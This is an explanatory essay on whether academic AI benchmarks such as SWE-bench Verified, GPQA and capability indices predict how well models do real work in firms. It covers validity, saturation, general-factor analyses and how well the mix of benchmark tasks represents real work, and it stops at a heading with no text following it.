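# Whether academic benchmarks are a good guide to how well AI systems do useful work in firms

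## What is an academic benchmark, and what would make it a good guide to work?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them, so that the scores of different AI systems can be compared. An academic benchmark takes its tasks from examinations or from the problems of a research community. Each task has an answer that can be checked, such as the solution to a multiple-choice chemistry question or a fix for a bug in public software. Developers publish their scores when they release a model, and independent organisations gather the scores into ranked tables called leaderboards. Few firms need an AI system to answer chemistry questions, but firms consult these leaderboards when choosing one.

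### One task, from bug report to score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, all taken from real bugs or requests in twelve public software projects. One task, django-11099, is small enough to follow from start to finish.

Django is free software for building websites in the programming language Python. Robert Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported a flaw in the two components that check whether a username is acceptable. Each compares the name with a regular expression, a pattern that text must match. The pattern was `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits, underscores and the marks . @ + and - from the beginning (`^`) to the end (`$`). In Python, however, `$` also matches just before a final newline, the invisible character that ends a line, so the components accepted usernames that ended with a newline. Grosse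 suggested `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, in which `\Z` matches only at the very end of the text, and called the change trivial.

The faulty code is two lines in one file, each containing the old pattern. The model has to find them. It gets the text of the report and the whole code base as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). The human contributor's patch replaced the dollar sign with `\Z` in both lines and changed nothing else.

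The model works through a harness, the software that lets it open files, run commands and submit its work, and that sets its limits. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) summarises how two AI agents handled this item. Both put Grosse's suggested pattern into the right two lines, but most managers would prefer the way the second agent worked. The first wrote two test scripts that crashed because they lacked Django's settings, then a third that tested the pattern in isolation. It never ran Django's own tests, and it left all three scripts in the code base. The second ran Django's 494 tests of its login system, all of which passed, and changed nothing beyond those two lines.

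The grader is a program that judges a patch only by running tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), it runs two sets that the model has not seen, and the patch must pass every test in both. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, and catch a patch that breaks something that used to work. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of the relevant Django test file, has one test for each of the two username components, with names that the component must accept ("joe", "René") and names that it must refuse, including one that ends in a newline. Both tests fail on the old code. Most of the file's other tests concern passwords, such as a check that seven characters are too few, and a username fix ought to leave them passing. Since both agents wrote the same pattern into the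 same two lines, they should get the same mark. Brand and Denain point out that the grader runs only the test files that the human contributor changed, so damage elsewhere in Django can go unnoticed.

A pass counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The score is the average over the tasks:

$$S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_j$$

where $M$ is the number of tasks and $s_j$ the result on task $j$. If one regards the tasks as a sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the score has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{S(1-S)/M}$. At 80% on 500 tasks that is 1.8 percentage points, and two equally good models could easily come out three or four points apart by luck (a task-by-task comparison narrows this somewhat).

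The harness can change a score far more than chance does. OpenAI found that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller and easier selection of SWE-bench tasks, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. For this reason, the SWE-bench website has a separate view for comparing the models themselves, in addition to its main leaderboard of whole systems.

The grader can also be wrong. In another item, django-11790, users wanted the web page to include a login field's maximum length again. The original test requires the program to store the length as the integer 255. Many patches failed because they stored the text "255", even though this produces exactly the same page. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that when the test checked the page instead, 22 of 23 regraded patches passed. "Verified" in the benchmark's name refers to an earlier attempt to remove such cases. *SWE-bench* (2023)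 introduced the original set of 2,294 problems, of which the best model at the time solved 1.96%. OpenAI then had 93 developers screen 1,699 of these, with three people checking each problem, and discarded 68.3% of that sample for vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults.

It was not enough, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, by which time the best score had reached 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers examined 138 tasks that one of the company's models could not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated a year earlier. OpenAI also found contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. In one example, Google's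 Gemini 3 Flash was given little more than the label of the item described above, django-11099, and reproduced the human patch, including the line numbers.

Two other academic benchmarks will come up often. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the field score 65% on them, and skilled outsiders with free use of the web score 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of subjects, each with a short answer that a grader can check. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), described it as the last closed-ended test of its kind.

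### Ranking, level and trend

Leaderboard rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise, writes Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, add investors, marketers and policymakers to the readership. The developers read them too: OpenAI adopted SWE-bench partly to track whether its models were becoming able to act dangerously on their own. Many readers see only a capability index, a single number that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a widely used leaderboard, gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 first place with an index of 64.9, from ten benchmarks. (On about 8% of the tasks a safety mechanism had handed the work to an older model, so even here the score belonged to a system with more than one part.)

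These readers want different things from a score, so "a good guide to work" can have at least three meanings. A purchasing manager relies on *ranking*, the assumption that the higher-scoring of two models is the better buy. Someone who wants to know how much work a model could take over relies on *level*, the assumption that a model scoring 60% can do about 60% of such work. A forecaster relies on *trend*, the assumption that year-to-year gains on tests become gains at work.

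A benchmark might predict how models rank at work, how often they succeed or how much they improve over time, and evidence that it predicts one of these need not be evidence that it predicts the others. Suppose that model A scores 80% on a benchmark and model B scores 70%, and that in an insurance office they complete 40% and 35% of jobs to the manager's satisfaction. The benchmark ranked the models correctly, but its scores were twice their success rates in the office. If A's successor scores 90% and completes 41% of jobs satisfactorily, a ten-point gain on the benchmark has brought a gain of only one point at work, though a firm that bought the top scorer each time would have chosen correctly both times.

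Level is the most demanding of the three because it requires the benchmark's tasks to resemble the firm's in kind and proportion, and its grader to apply the standard the firm would. SWE-bench Verified is far from representative of programming as a whole. According to figures that Brand and Denain collect, its annotators judged that an experienced engineer could make about 90% of the fixes in under an hour, and 87% of the tasks are bug fixes. Django alone supplies nearly half of the tasks. A model that scores 60% can make 60% of these small, clearly described repairs to well-known public code, though whether the projects' maintainers would accept the patches that pass is a separate question. If a firm's programmers mostly build new features in private code from vague instructions, the score tells it little about what share of its own tasks the model could do.

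A benchmark made up of small repairs can still rank models correctly for larger ones, if the model that is better at small repairs is generally better at large ones too. But which model is the better buy also depends on price, speed and the cost of mistakes, which this kind of score leaves out. Judging a trend is partly a matter of ranking older and newer models, but it also requires knowing how much models have improved and what that improvement does for the firm. A model might do more of the work without raising the firm's output, because the bottleneck is elsewhere.

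### Two kinds of validity

Psychologists met the same difficulty long ago with tests for people. Suppose a wholesaler gives applicants for a bookkeeping job a written arithmetic test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. If the questions are written in long, tangled sentences, applicants who calculate well but read slowly will do badly, and the test will partly measure reading. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts some other outcome that matters, such as how well the applicants keep books a year later.

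How accurately a test measures a skill and how well it predicts performance at work are separate questions. The arithmetic test might be flawless and still predict nothing, because software does all the sums in the wholesaler's office and the errors come from misfiled invoices. If a bookkeeper there spends the day reading confusing letters from suppliers, the badly worded version might predict performance rather well. An employer could be satisfied with that version, but it would be a poor basis for claims about who can add, and relying on it would be risky if the job changed.

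*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest survey of construct validity in AI benchmarks. It treats predictive validity as one aspect of construct validity in a broad sense. For the survey, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of them a reader cannot tell a real lead from the kind of luck calculated above. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 31% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting, which is the closest the survey comes to the question a firm would ask.

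One of their examples shows how a benchmark's choice of problems can unintentionally mislead. Some benchmarks borrow problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition that contestants sit without a calculator, so the problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success on them therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers like those in a firm's accounts.

The survey has limits, though none of them could make 16% a respectable figure. A benchmark published without an argument for its validity is unsupported but may still be valid. The articles come from six leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024, so the survey leaves out tests that AI companies published themselves, including some that buyers now look at. When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

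### Saturation

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation on 60 benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio $R$, then computed an index, $e^{-R^2}$, which is close to 1 when $R$ is small and falls toward 0 as $R$ grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

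The figure of "nearly half" is less certain than it sounds because it depends on how they estimate the noise. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of tasks in the formula, where one would expect the number itself. Take a benchmark of 500 tasks on which the top model scores 80% and the fifth-ranked model 77%. With the square root (about 22), the index is 0.94, in their highest band. With the full 500, it is 0.26, in their second-lowest. When they tested this choice, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% stayed in the same band. Using the full count would make fewer benchmarks look saturated. The evidence that saturation rises with age is also tentative. 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those over five, and that trend, taken alone, was not statistically significant.

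For a buyer, saturation first makes it harder to rank the models at the top of the table, where most of the attention goes. It doesn't stop scores from showing how well a model does the task. Akhtar and colleagues stress that when a test is sound, scores bunched near the ceiling may simply mean that models have mastered the task, which is good news for anyone who needs that task done. Saturation is worse for a forecaster, because a score near its ceiling has little room to rise, however much the models improve.

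### Why people use them anyway

Running a benchmark is cheap compared with the wages and disruption of a trial with a firm's own staff. A full run of a benchmark for AI agents can still cost more than $2,000, which Johnson and Helm think is expensive enough to want a shortcut. They use results from twenty tasks and the records of earlier systems to predict the full SWE-bench Verified score, with an average error of about four points. Benchmarks also give results sooner. Anyone with access to a new model can test it in the week of its release, or before, while evidence from customers comes only after they have used it long enough to notice a difference.

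Benchmark scores are also comparable, at least when one organisation runs every test in the same way. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which Zhu captured on 6 July 2026, held results for 548 configurations under a single harness, far more than a wholesaler would test on its own invoices. Each configuration is one model at one setting for how long it may reason.

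## Do models that do well on academic tests also do well on tests of professional work?

They usually do. The strongest statistical argument for academic benchmarks is that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on very different ones, so a model that is good at physics is usually good at programming and at tasks modelled on office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. For example, if five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one test and B, A, C, E, D on another, the rank correlation is 0.8.

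Scores on benchmarks from the same category were only modestly more correlated than scores on benchmarks from different categories. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Zhu found a similar pattern among twelve benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, four of them work benchmarks. Every pair was positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79, and the work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

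The true links may be stronger still. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on an older leaderboard and concluded that the usual way of reporting scores understates how closely benchmarks are related.

### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a general factor, *g*, explained the pattern. Several researchers have since treated AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does this with 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks.

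Factor analysis is the method that grew out of Spearman's observation. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then supposes that each score comes from one or more hidden quantities, called factors, plus something peculiar to that benchmark. With a single factor, a model's score on benchmark $j$ is

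$$z_j = \lambda_j f + \varepsilon_j$$

where $f$ is the model's position on the factor, $\lambda_j$ (the "loading") is how strongly benchmark $j$ depends on it, and $\varepsilon_j$ is everything else, luck included. If this picture is right, the correlation between any two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

Suppose a science quiz has a loading of 0.9 on the general factor and two office tests each have a loading of 0.8. If the general factor accounts for everything the tests have in common, the quiz should correlate with each office test at 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), and the office tests with each other at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). If the office tests instead correlate at 0.85, they share something beyond the general factor, and the analyst has a reason to add a second factor for office work.

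Real correlations never match exactly, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding factors. In a common one, parallel analysis, the analyst generates tables of random numbers the same size as the real data table and keeps only the factors larger than those from the random tables.

### How to put 38 benchmarks on one scale

Factor analysis works best on a full table, but few models have taken every test. Nobody runs a 2019 model on Humanity's Last Exam, where it would score about zero, and nobody learns much from giving this year's models a test from 2019. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills about a fifth of the table. Their method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale, and assumes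 that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4, a model with capability 1 would score 2%, one with capability 2.5 would score 88%, and one with capability 3 would score 98%. This benchmark is informative about models with capabilities between roughly 1.5 and 2.5 and nearly useless outside that range.

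A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the 1,324 real ones. When the same models have scores on both an easy and a hard benchmark, those scores show how much harder the second is. This lets the method compare two models that never took the same test. Ho and colleagues left out models with three scores or fewer, because they do little to help compare the difficulty of different benchmarks.

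For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a single number per model explained 81% of the variance on average. This means the squared errors of its predictions were 19% as large as those from guessing the average score every time. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, it explained 71%.

The capability scale also predicted a measure outside the table, the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR estimates for each model. This is the length of software task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models. On the rest, it explained 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified alone predicted time horizons worse than a constant guess. Averaging over many tests evidently removes much of what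 is peculiar to each one, so an index is a better starting point than any single score for a buyer who wants to know which models are generally strong. But METR's tasks are themselves tests, and Ho and colleagues warn that the benchmarks behind their scale often lack realism and favour mathematics and reasoning.

The published index is scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI calls the absolute values meaningless by themselves, so a firm can't tell from a score of 160 how much of its work a model could do. The index also depends on how the benchmarks are chosen. If someone split a benchmark in half and entered the halves separately, it would count roughly double. Some indices already include tests of professional work. Artificial Analysis now combines nine tests in its index, including its own version of GDPval, so a firm that follows it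 is not relying on academic scores alone.

### Why is there a general factor?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things.

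The scores would look much the same under either explanation, but the difference matters to a firm whose work appears in no benchmark, such as the wholesaler with misfiled invoices. If the deep explanation is right, a model that gets better at science questions will probably get better at sorting invoices too, even if its developer has never thought about invoices. If the contingent explanation is right, this will happen only if the developer has trained the model on something similar, so a forecaster cannot assume that progress on tests will spread to work that developers haven't targeted.

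The essay finds a little evidence for the contingent explanation. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. The first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights on all of its leading benchmarks. The second was only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers but poor at vision and mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the essay calls this component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on models that write code and act on their own, and this had not also made them exceptional at mathematics.

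Scores on different tests may also correlate because larger models do better on all of them. Similarly, if a school gave the same tests to pupils aged six to sixteen, spelling and long jump results would correlate because older children are better at both. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, checked this on models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 19 sets of puzzles that range from logical deduction to judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The mean rank correlation between scores on the different sets was 0.64. He then predicted each score from the model's size alone and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores, and the mean fell to 0.48. Size therefore accounts for part of the general factor, though a moderate correlation remained.

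A plain factor analysis of the same scores gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and size explained about 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns proposes a better model, in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores along an S-shaped curve. This model gives two large factors, of 41% and 36%, in place of the dominant one. Kearns presents this as removing a stand-in for size, but that is doubtful, because a version he fitted with the curve but without size split the factor in almost the same way (41% and 37%). The curve therefore seems to account for most of the split.

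His prediction test is more favourable to benchmarks. For each set of puzzles, he fitted his equations to the weakest 80% of the scores and used them to predict the strongest 20%. Predictions based on a model's scores on the other puzzles had less than half the squared error of predictions based on the model's size. His equations also had smaller errors on average than the older principal-component method, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

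### How well do the other tests predict a work benchmark?

Developers of the leading models rarely publish their models' sizes, so Zhu used release dates instead. Of the leaderboard's 548 model configurations, 421 had enough scores to qualify, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, because the work benchmarks are newer and cost more to run. His main results come from those 96.

The four work benchmarks differ in how closely they resemble office work. In GDPval, judges compare models' versions of professional documents and other products. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of tasks at a computer's command line. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, which is set in a bank, the model has a customer-service conversation with a simulated user, and the test checks whether a database has the right entries at the end. The other eight benchmarks include GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, two tests of coding, and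 tests of physics, factual knowledge, long documents and following instructions.

For the prediction test, Zhu withheld one work benchmark at a time and predicted scores on it from scores on the other eleven benchmarks. He divided the 96 configurations into five groups, fitted the prediction on four and tested it on the fifth, so that he never tested the prediction on a configuration used to fit it. The table gives the share of the variance in scores that the predictions explained, averaged over the four work benchmarks.

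| What Zhu predicted from | Variance explained in the withheld work benchmark |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model size | 46% |
| A plain average of the other eleven scores | 77% |
| The first factor alone | 11% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 80% |

A plain average accounts for 77% of the variance between models on a work benchmark left out of that average, a correlation of about 0.88. This is the best single figure in favour of using general scores to compare models. The typical error was a little under half a standard deviation, roughly the gap between a middling model and one that outperforms two-thirds of the others. The average can therefore distinguish strong models from weak ones, but it can easily misrank models of similar ability. Even on GDPval, where three factors explained 88% of the variance, one version of xAI's Grok 4.3 scored more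 than a standard deviation above its predicted result.

The 77% reflects the predictive value of work benchmarks as well as academic ones. When Zhu withheld τ³-Banking, the average still included GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ²-Bench. He acknowledges that withholding all four work benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test, but he did not run it. Academic tests make up eight of the eleven predictors, and they correlate with the work benchmarks almost as well as those benchmarks do with each other. A purely academic average would therefore probably predict almost as well, though nobody has measured how well on these data.

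The improvement from 77% to 81% deserves less weight. It held up when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, and with anywhere from two to five factors, though the first factor alone was, oddly, almost useless. But it depended on linear methods, which predict by adding up weighted inputs. With two methods that use decision trees, which split the models into groups step by step, the three factors predicted all four work benchmarks less well than the plain average did. Zhu has reason to prefer the linear methods, because they fitted better overall and 96 rows is little data for decision trees. Even so, the gain is not specific to work, since three factors also improved the predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks. Someone who wants a quick comparison loses little accuracy by using the average.

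### Do work benchmarks measure something of their own?

By the rule Zhu had set in advance, the benchmarks do not split into separate factors, because parallel analysis kept only one. The first factor had a size of 9.53, well above the 1.79 that random data would usually produce at most. The second had a size of 0.91, below the corresponding limit of 1.57. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share.

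Release date explains about half of the variation in that factor ($R^2 = 0.505$). Much of this is real progress, since newer models have better data and methods behind them, but a leaderboard with models from several years largely sorts them by age. Zhu then subtracted from every score what the release date would predict and ran the analysis again. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. His plan had called for a drop of 15 points, so he reported the prediction as failed. The margin of error for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so neither its size nor the near miss means much.

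After this adjustment, the random-data rule still kept one factor. In the three-factor version, all four work benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor, from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1. It is too early to call this a factor for office work, because a second, harder set of command-line tasks also loaded on it at 0.82, and a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers loaded at 0.69. GPQA's loading was 0.01. Zhu treats the three-factor version as exploratory, and the loadings are uncertain. If the pattern is real, it suggests that a science quiz is a poorer guide to results on work benchmarks than a test of whether the model invents facts, at least for comparing models of similar age.

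He turns his method into a procedure that anyone publishing a new benchmark can follow. For example, an association of insurers might build a test of claims handling, and a leaderboard might run it on a hundred models.

1. The insurers subtract the effect of release date from the scores on every benchmark, run a factor analysis on what is left, and see whether the claims test separates from the general factor.
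2. They withhold the claims test and predict it from the other benchmarks, once with a plain average and once with several factors, which they estimate afresh each time without the models they are about to predict. They then see whether the factors predict it better, by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. They use a linear method and report tree methods beside it.

Zhu would say that a benchmark that passes both steps adds a new construct to the leaderboard. One that passes only the second, as his four work benchmarks did as a group, shares something with the other tests beyond general capability but is not distinct from them. One that passes neither just remeasures the general progress of AI.

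The protocol is easy to run because it needs only scores and dates that leaderboards already publish. Its weakness is that the second step favors benchmarks whose scores can be predicted from the others. If handling claims takes a skill that no other test on the leaderboard measures, no combination of the other scores can predict the claims test well, and it could fail because it measures something new. Zhu accepts that such a benchmark needs an outside criterion, which for the insurers would be how well the same models handle real claims. His own study has no such criterion, because all its data are scores from one leaderboard and none measure a firm's output.

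### A cheap test for each occupation

A test written for a particular occupation might predict work benchmarks even better than general scores do. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) built a set of such tests, called EconEvals. They started from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of 1,016 occupations, 18,796 tasks and 2,087 more general "detailed work activities", such as writing computer code or maintaining medical records.

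They first looked for real examples. They searched about 4.5 million public conversations between people and chatbots for requests similar in meaning to a work activity, then used a series of language models to remove false matches. When they checked 50 of the matches by hand, 91% were right. But they found at least 50 requests for only 143 activities, about 7% of the total, and people had mostly not asked public chatbots about the rest.

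To fill the gaps, they had a language model play a worker in a given occupation, with an employer and some years of experience. An interviewer asked this worker for a prompt that had saved nearly all the time a task takes. A stronger model then checked that someone in the job would really do this and that the prompt contained everything needed to answer it. If the prompt failed, the interviewer asked for one that had saved a little less time, and so on. Without this procedure, the models tended to produce prompts that just reworded the task description.

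Wan and colleagues ran ten models on 226 of these tests, each with 50 requests. A model judge compared every answer with one from a reference model, OpenAI's o3-mini. For each of the 43 occupations that also appear in GDPval, they compared how the two sets of tests ranked the models. The average rank correlation was 0.67. Their tests cost less than $1,000 to write, and they estimate, with low to medium confidence, that GDPval's tasks cost at least $500,000.

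They also compared their tests with generic capability benchmarks as predictors of GDPval. The occupational tests predicted it as well or better in most cases, and seven of nine comparisons were statistically significant. This suggests that matching a test to the occupation helps a little, but the evidence comes from only ten models. For a single occupation, a rank correlation of 0.67 over ten models is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces the noise from the choice of tasks, but not the uncertainty from having so few models.

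Other results from the same study look more like Zhu's general factor. The ranking of models hardly changed from one work activity to the next. Of the tests on real requests, 37 had a clear winner, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b won 35 of them. Rankings on activities that appeared in the real conversations were also similar to rankings on activities that did not, with an average correlation of 0.86. Some of this consistency may not reflect ability, since a judge that prefers a certain style of answer would also favour the same model everywhere. The gaps between models were widest on activities that involve advising or instructing people and narrowest on those that involve keeping records, so an office that mainly keeps records may have less to gain from picking the top model.

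Wan and colleagues acknowledge that EconEvals represents professional work less fully than GDPval. Each EconEvals task is a single request for a written answer, which might involve some legal research. GDPval tasks are closer to requiring a finished product, such as a legal brief. The ten models tested, which include GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind the current ones.

### Models on sale at the same time

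Firms usually choose among models on sale at the same time, and the correlations above are bound to be weaker for those models. Epoch AI says its own correlations are higher because they include models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. A benchmark that covers only recent models is more likely to rank them differently from other benchmarks.

An illustrative calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let $x$ be a model's average score on general benchmarks and $y$ its score on a work benchmark, both measured in standard deviations across all models, old and new. If their correlation is $r$, the best straight-line prediction is

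$$y = r x + e$$

where the error $e$ has variance $1 - r^2$. Now take only the models on sale today, and suppose that their average scores have a fraction $u$ of the original spread. The part of $y$ that $x$ predicts shrinks with the spread, to a variance of $r^2u^2$, but the errors stay as large as before. The correlation among these models is therefore

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

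With $r = 0.88$, as in Zhu's data, and $u = 1/3$, this gives

$$r' = \frac{0.293}{\sqrt{0.226 + 0.086}} \approx 0.53$$

The average score explains 77% of the variance in work-benchmark scores among all models, but only 28% among the contemporaries. If the scores follow a bell curve and two models are picked at random, the model with the higher average score also does better on the work benchmark 84% of the time in the full set and 68% of the time among the contemporaries, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

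The third is an assumption, chosen to show the effect, and nobody has measured it for the models a typical firm considers. With half the original spread the correlation would be 0.68, and with a fifth of it 0.35. The formula also assumes that the relationship is linear, that the same line fits old and new models, and that the errors are as large among today's models as in the full set. The correlation will be higher than these figures if current models are also more alike in their peculiarities, and lower if developers have begun to specialise.

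The leading models have similar recent scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. It is also smaller than the 90% interval for an earlier leader, OpenAI's o3, which ran from 145.3 to 148.5.

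At this range, the kind of work can matter more than the overall score. Astra's index was a record 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it was 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. A firm that chose the overall leader for programming would therefore have chosen the weaker model for that work, according to the index. Both companies have since released newer versions, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

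## Why can a model with a high average score fail on one firm's tasks?

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's own tasks, and hardly any firm does those tasks in the same proportions. If a model makes most of its mistakes on one kind of task, a firm that does a lot of that task will see a much higher error rate than the benchmark average. The size of the gap depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks and on how much the model's performance varies between them.

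### What the benchmarks contain

Programming tasks dominate, at least in benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act step by step in a web browser, a code base or other software. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sorted the 72,342 tasks in 43 such benchmarks by the kind of work they resemble. The tasks range from fixing reported bugs in SWE-bench to online shopping and travel planning.

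Wang and colleagues sorted the benchmark tasks using the O*NET catalogue, which groups occupations into 23 job families. Preparing adjusting journal entries, for instance, is a task of accountants, who belong to the family "Business and Financial Operations". Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to match each benchmark task to every branch of the catalogue that it fitted, and to do the same with a list of 41 general work activities, such as getting information. To save money, they drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped once new batches added almost no new branches, which left 10,288 tasks. The counts by field add up to 19,179, presumably because most tasks fitted more than one family.

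Computing and mathematics, a family with 7.6% of US employment, accounted for by far the largest share of these examples. Management made up 1.4%, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%, which is roughly 60 examples across all 43 benchmarks. Yet most work in these three fields is done on computers. When a language model classified the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation, it labeled 88% of management work as digital, along with 71% of architecture and engineering and 70% of legal work. The examples also lean heavily on getting information and working with computers, which represent only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment once each activity is weighted by its importance in each job. Few examples involve dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

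Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, because researchers favour tasks that are easy to describe in words and easy to check. They can check a bug fix by running tests, but nobody can judge a decision about which supplier to drop until months later, and they may not be able to even then.

GPT-5's sorting was fairly accurate. Two people checked 90 examples, and agreement was 90.9% for fields and 89.3% for activities. In a second check, on 20 examples from each benchmark, three graduate students agreed with the model on 92% and 93%. Most of the remaining disagreements were over tasks that fit two categories, such as building a music recommendation system, which could count as media work or programming. Errors of this size cannot explain the dominance of programming, but they are far larger than the 0.3% for legal work, so it is safest to read that figure as almost none.

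In the count, a test that every developer quotes can have as little weight as an obscure one, and sampling cut the office tasks in WorkArena from 16,833 to 300. The count also leaves out tests that ask for a single answer, which cover small pieces of work in some of the neglected fields, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Skill at programming may carry over to other work, as the correlations between benchmarks suggest, but a buyer in a field with no test of its own has no direct evidence that it does.

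Sorting by field also misses a difficulty found in many fields. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee in human resources who has to work out the official service dates of a group of staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources contradict each other, some of the information is confidential, and there is a deadline. A typical benchmark would supply the relevant facts, so the model would only have to do the calculation.

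Barres and colleagues list six conditions that make work inside an organisation hard, including scattered information, limited authority and colleagues with conflicting interests. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, only 118 (23%) are described as including any of the six. These benchmarks usually represent limited authority as a written policy and scattered information as documents to reconcile, and they almost never include work with colleagues.

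### How the task mix changes the error rate

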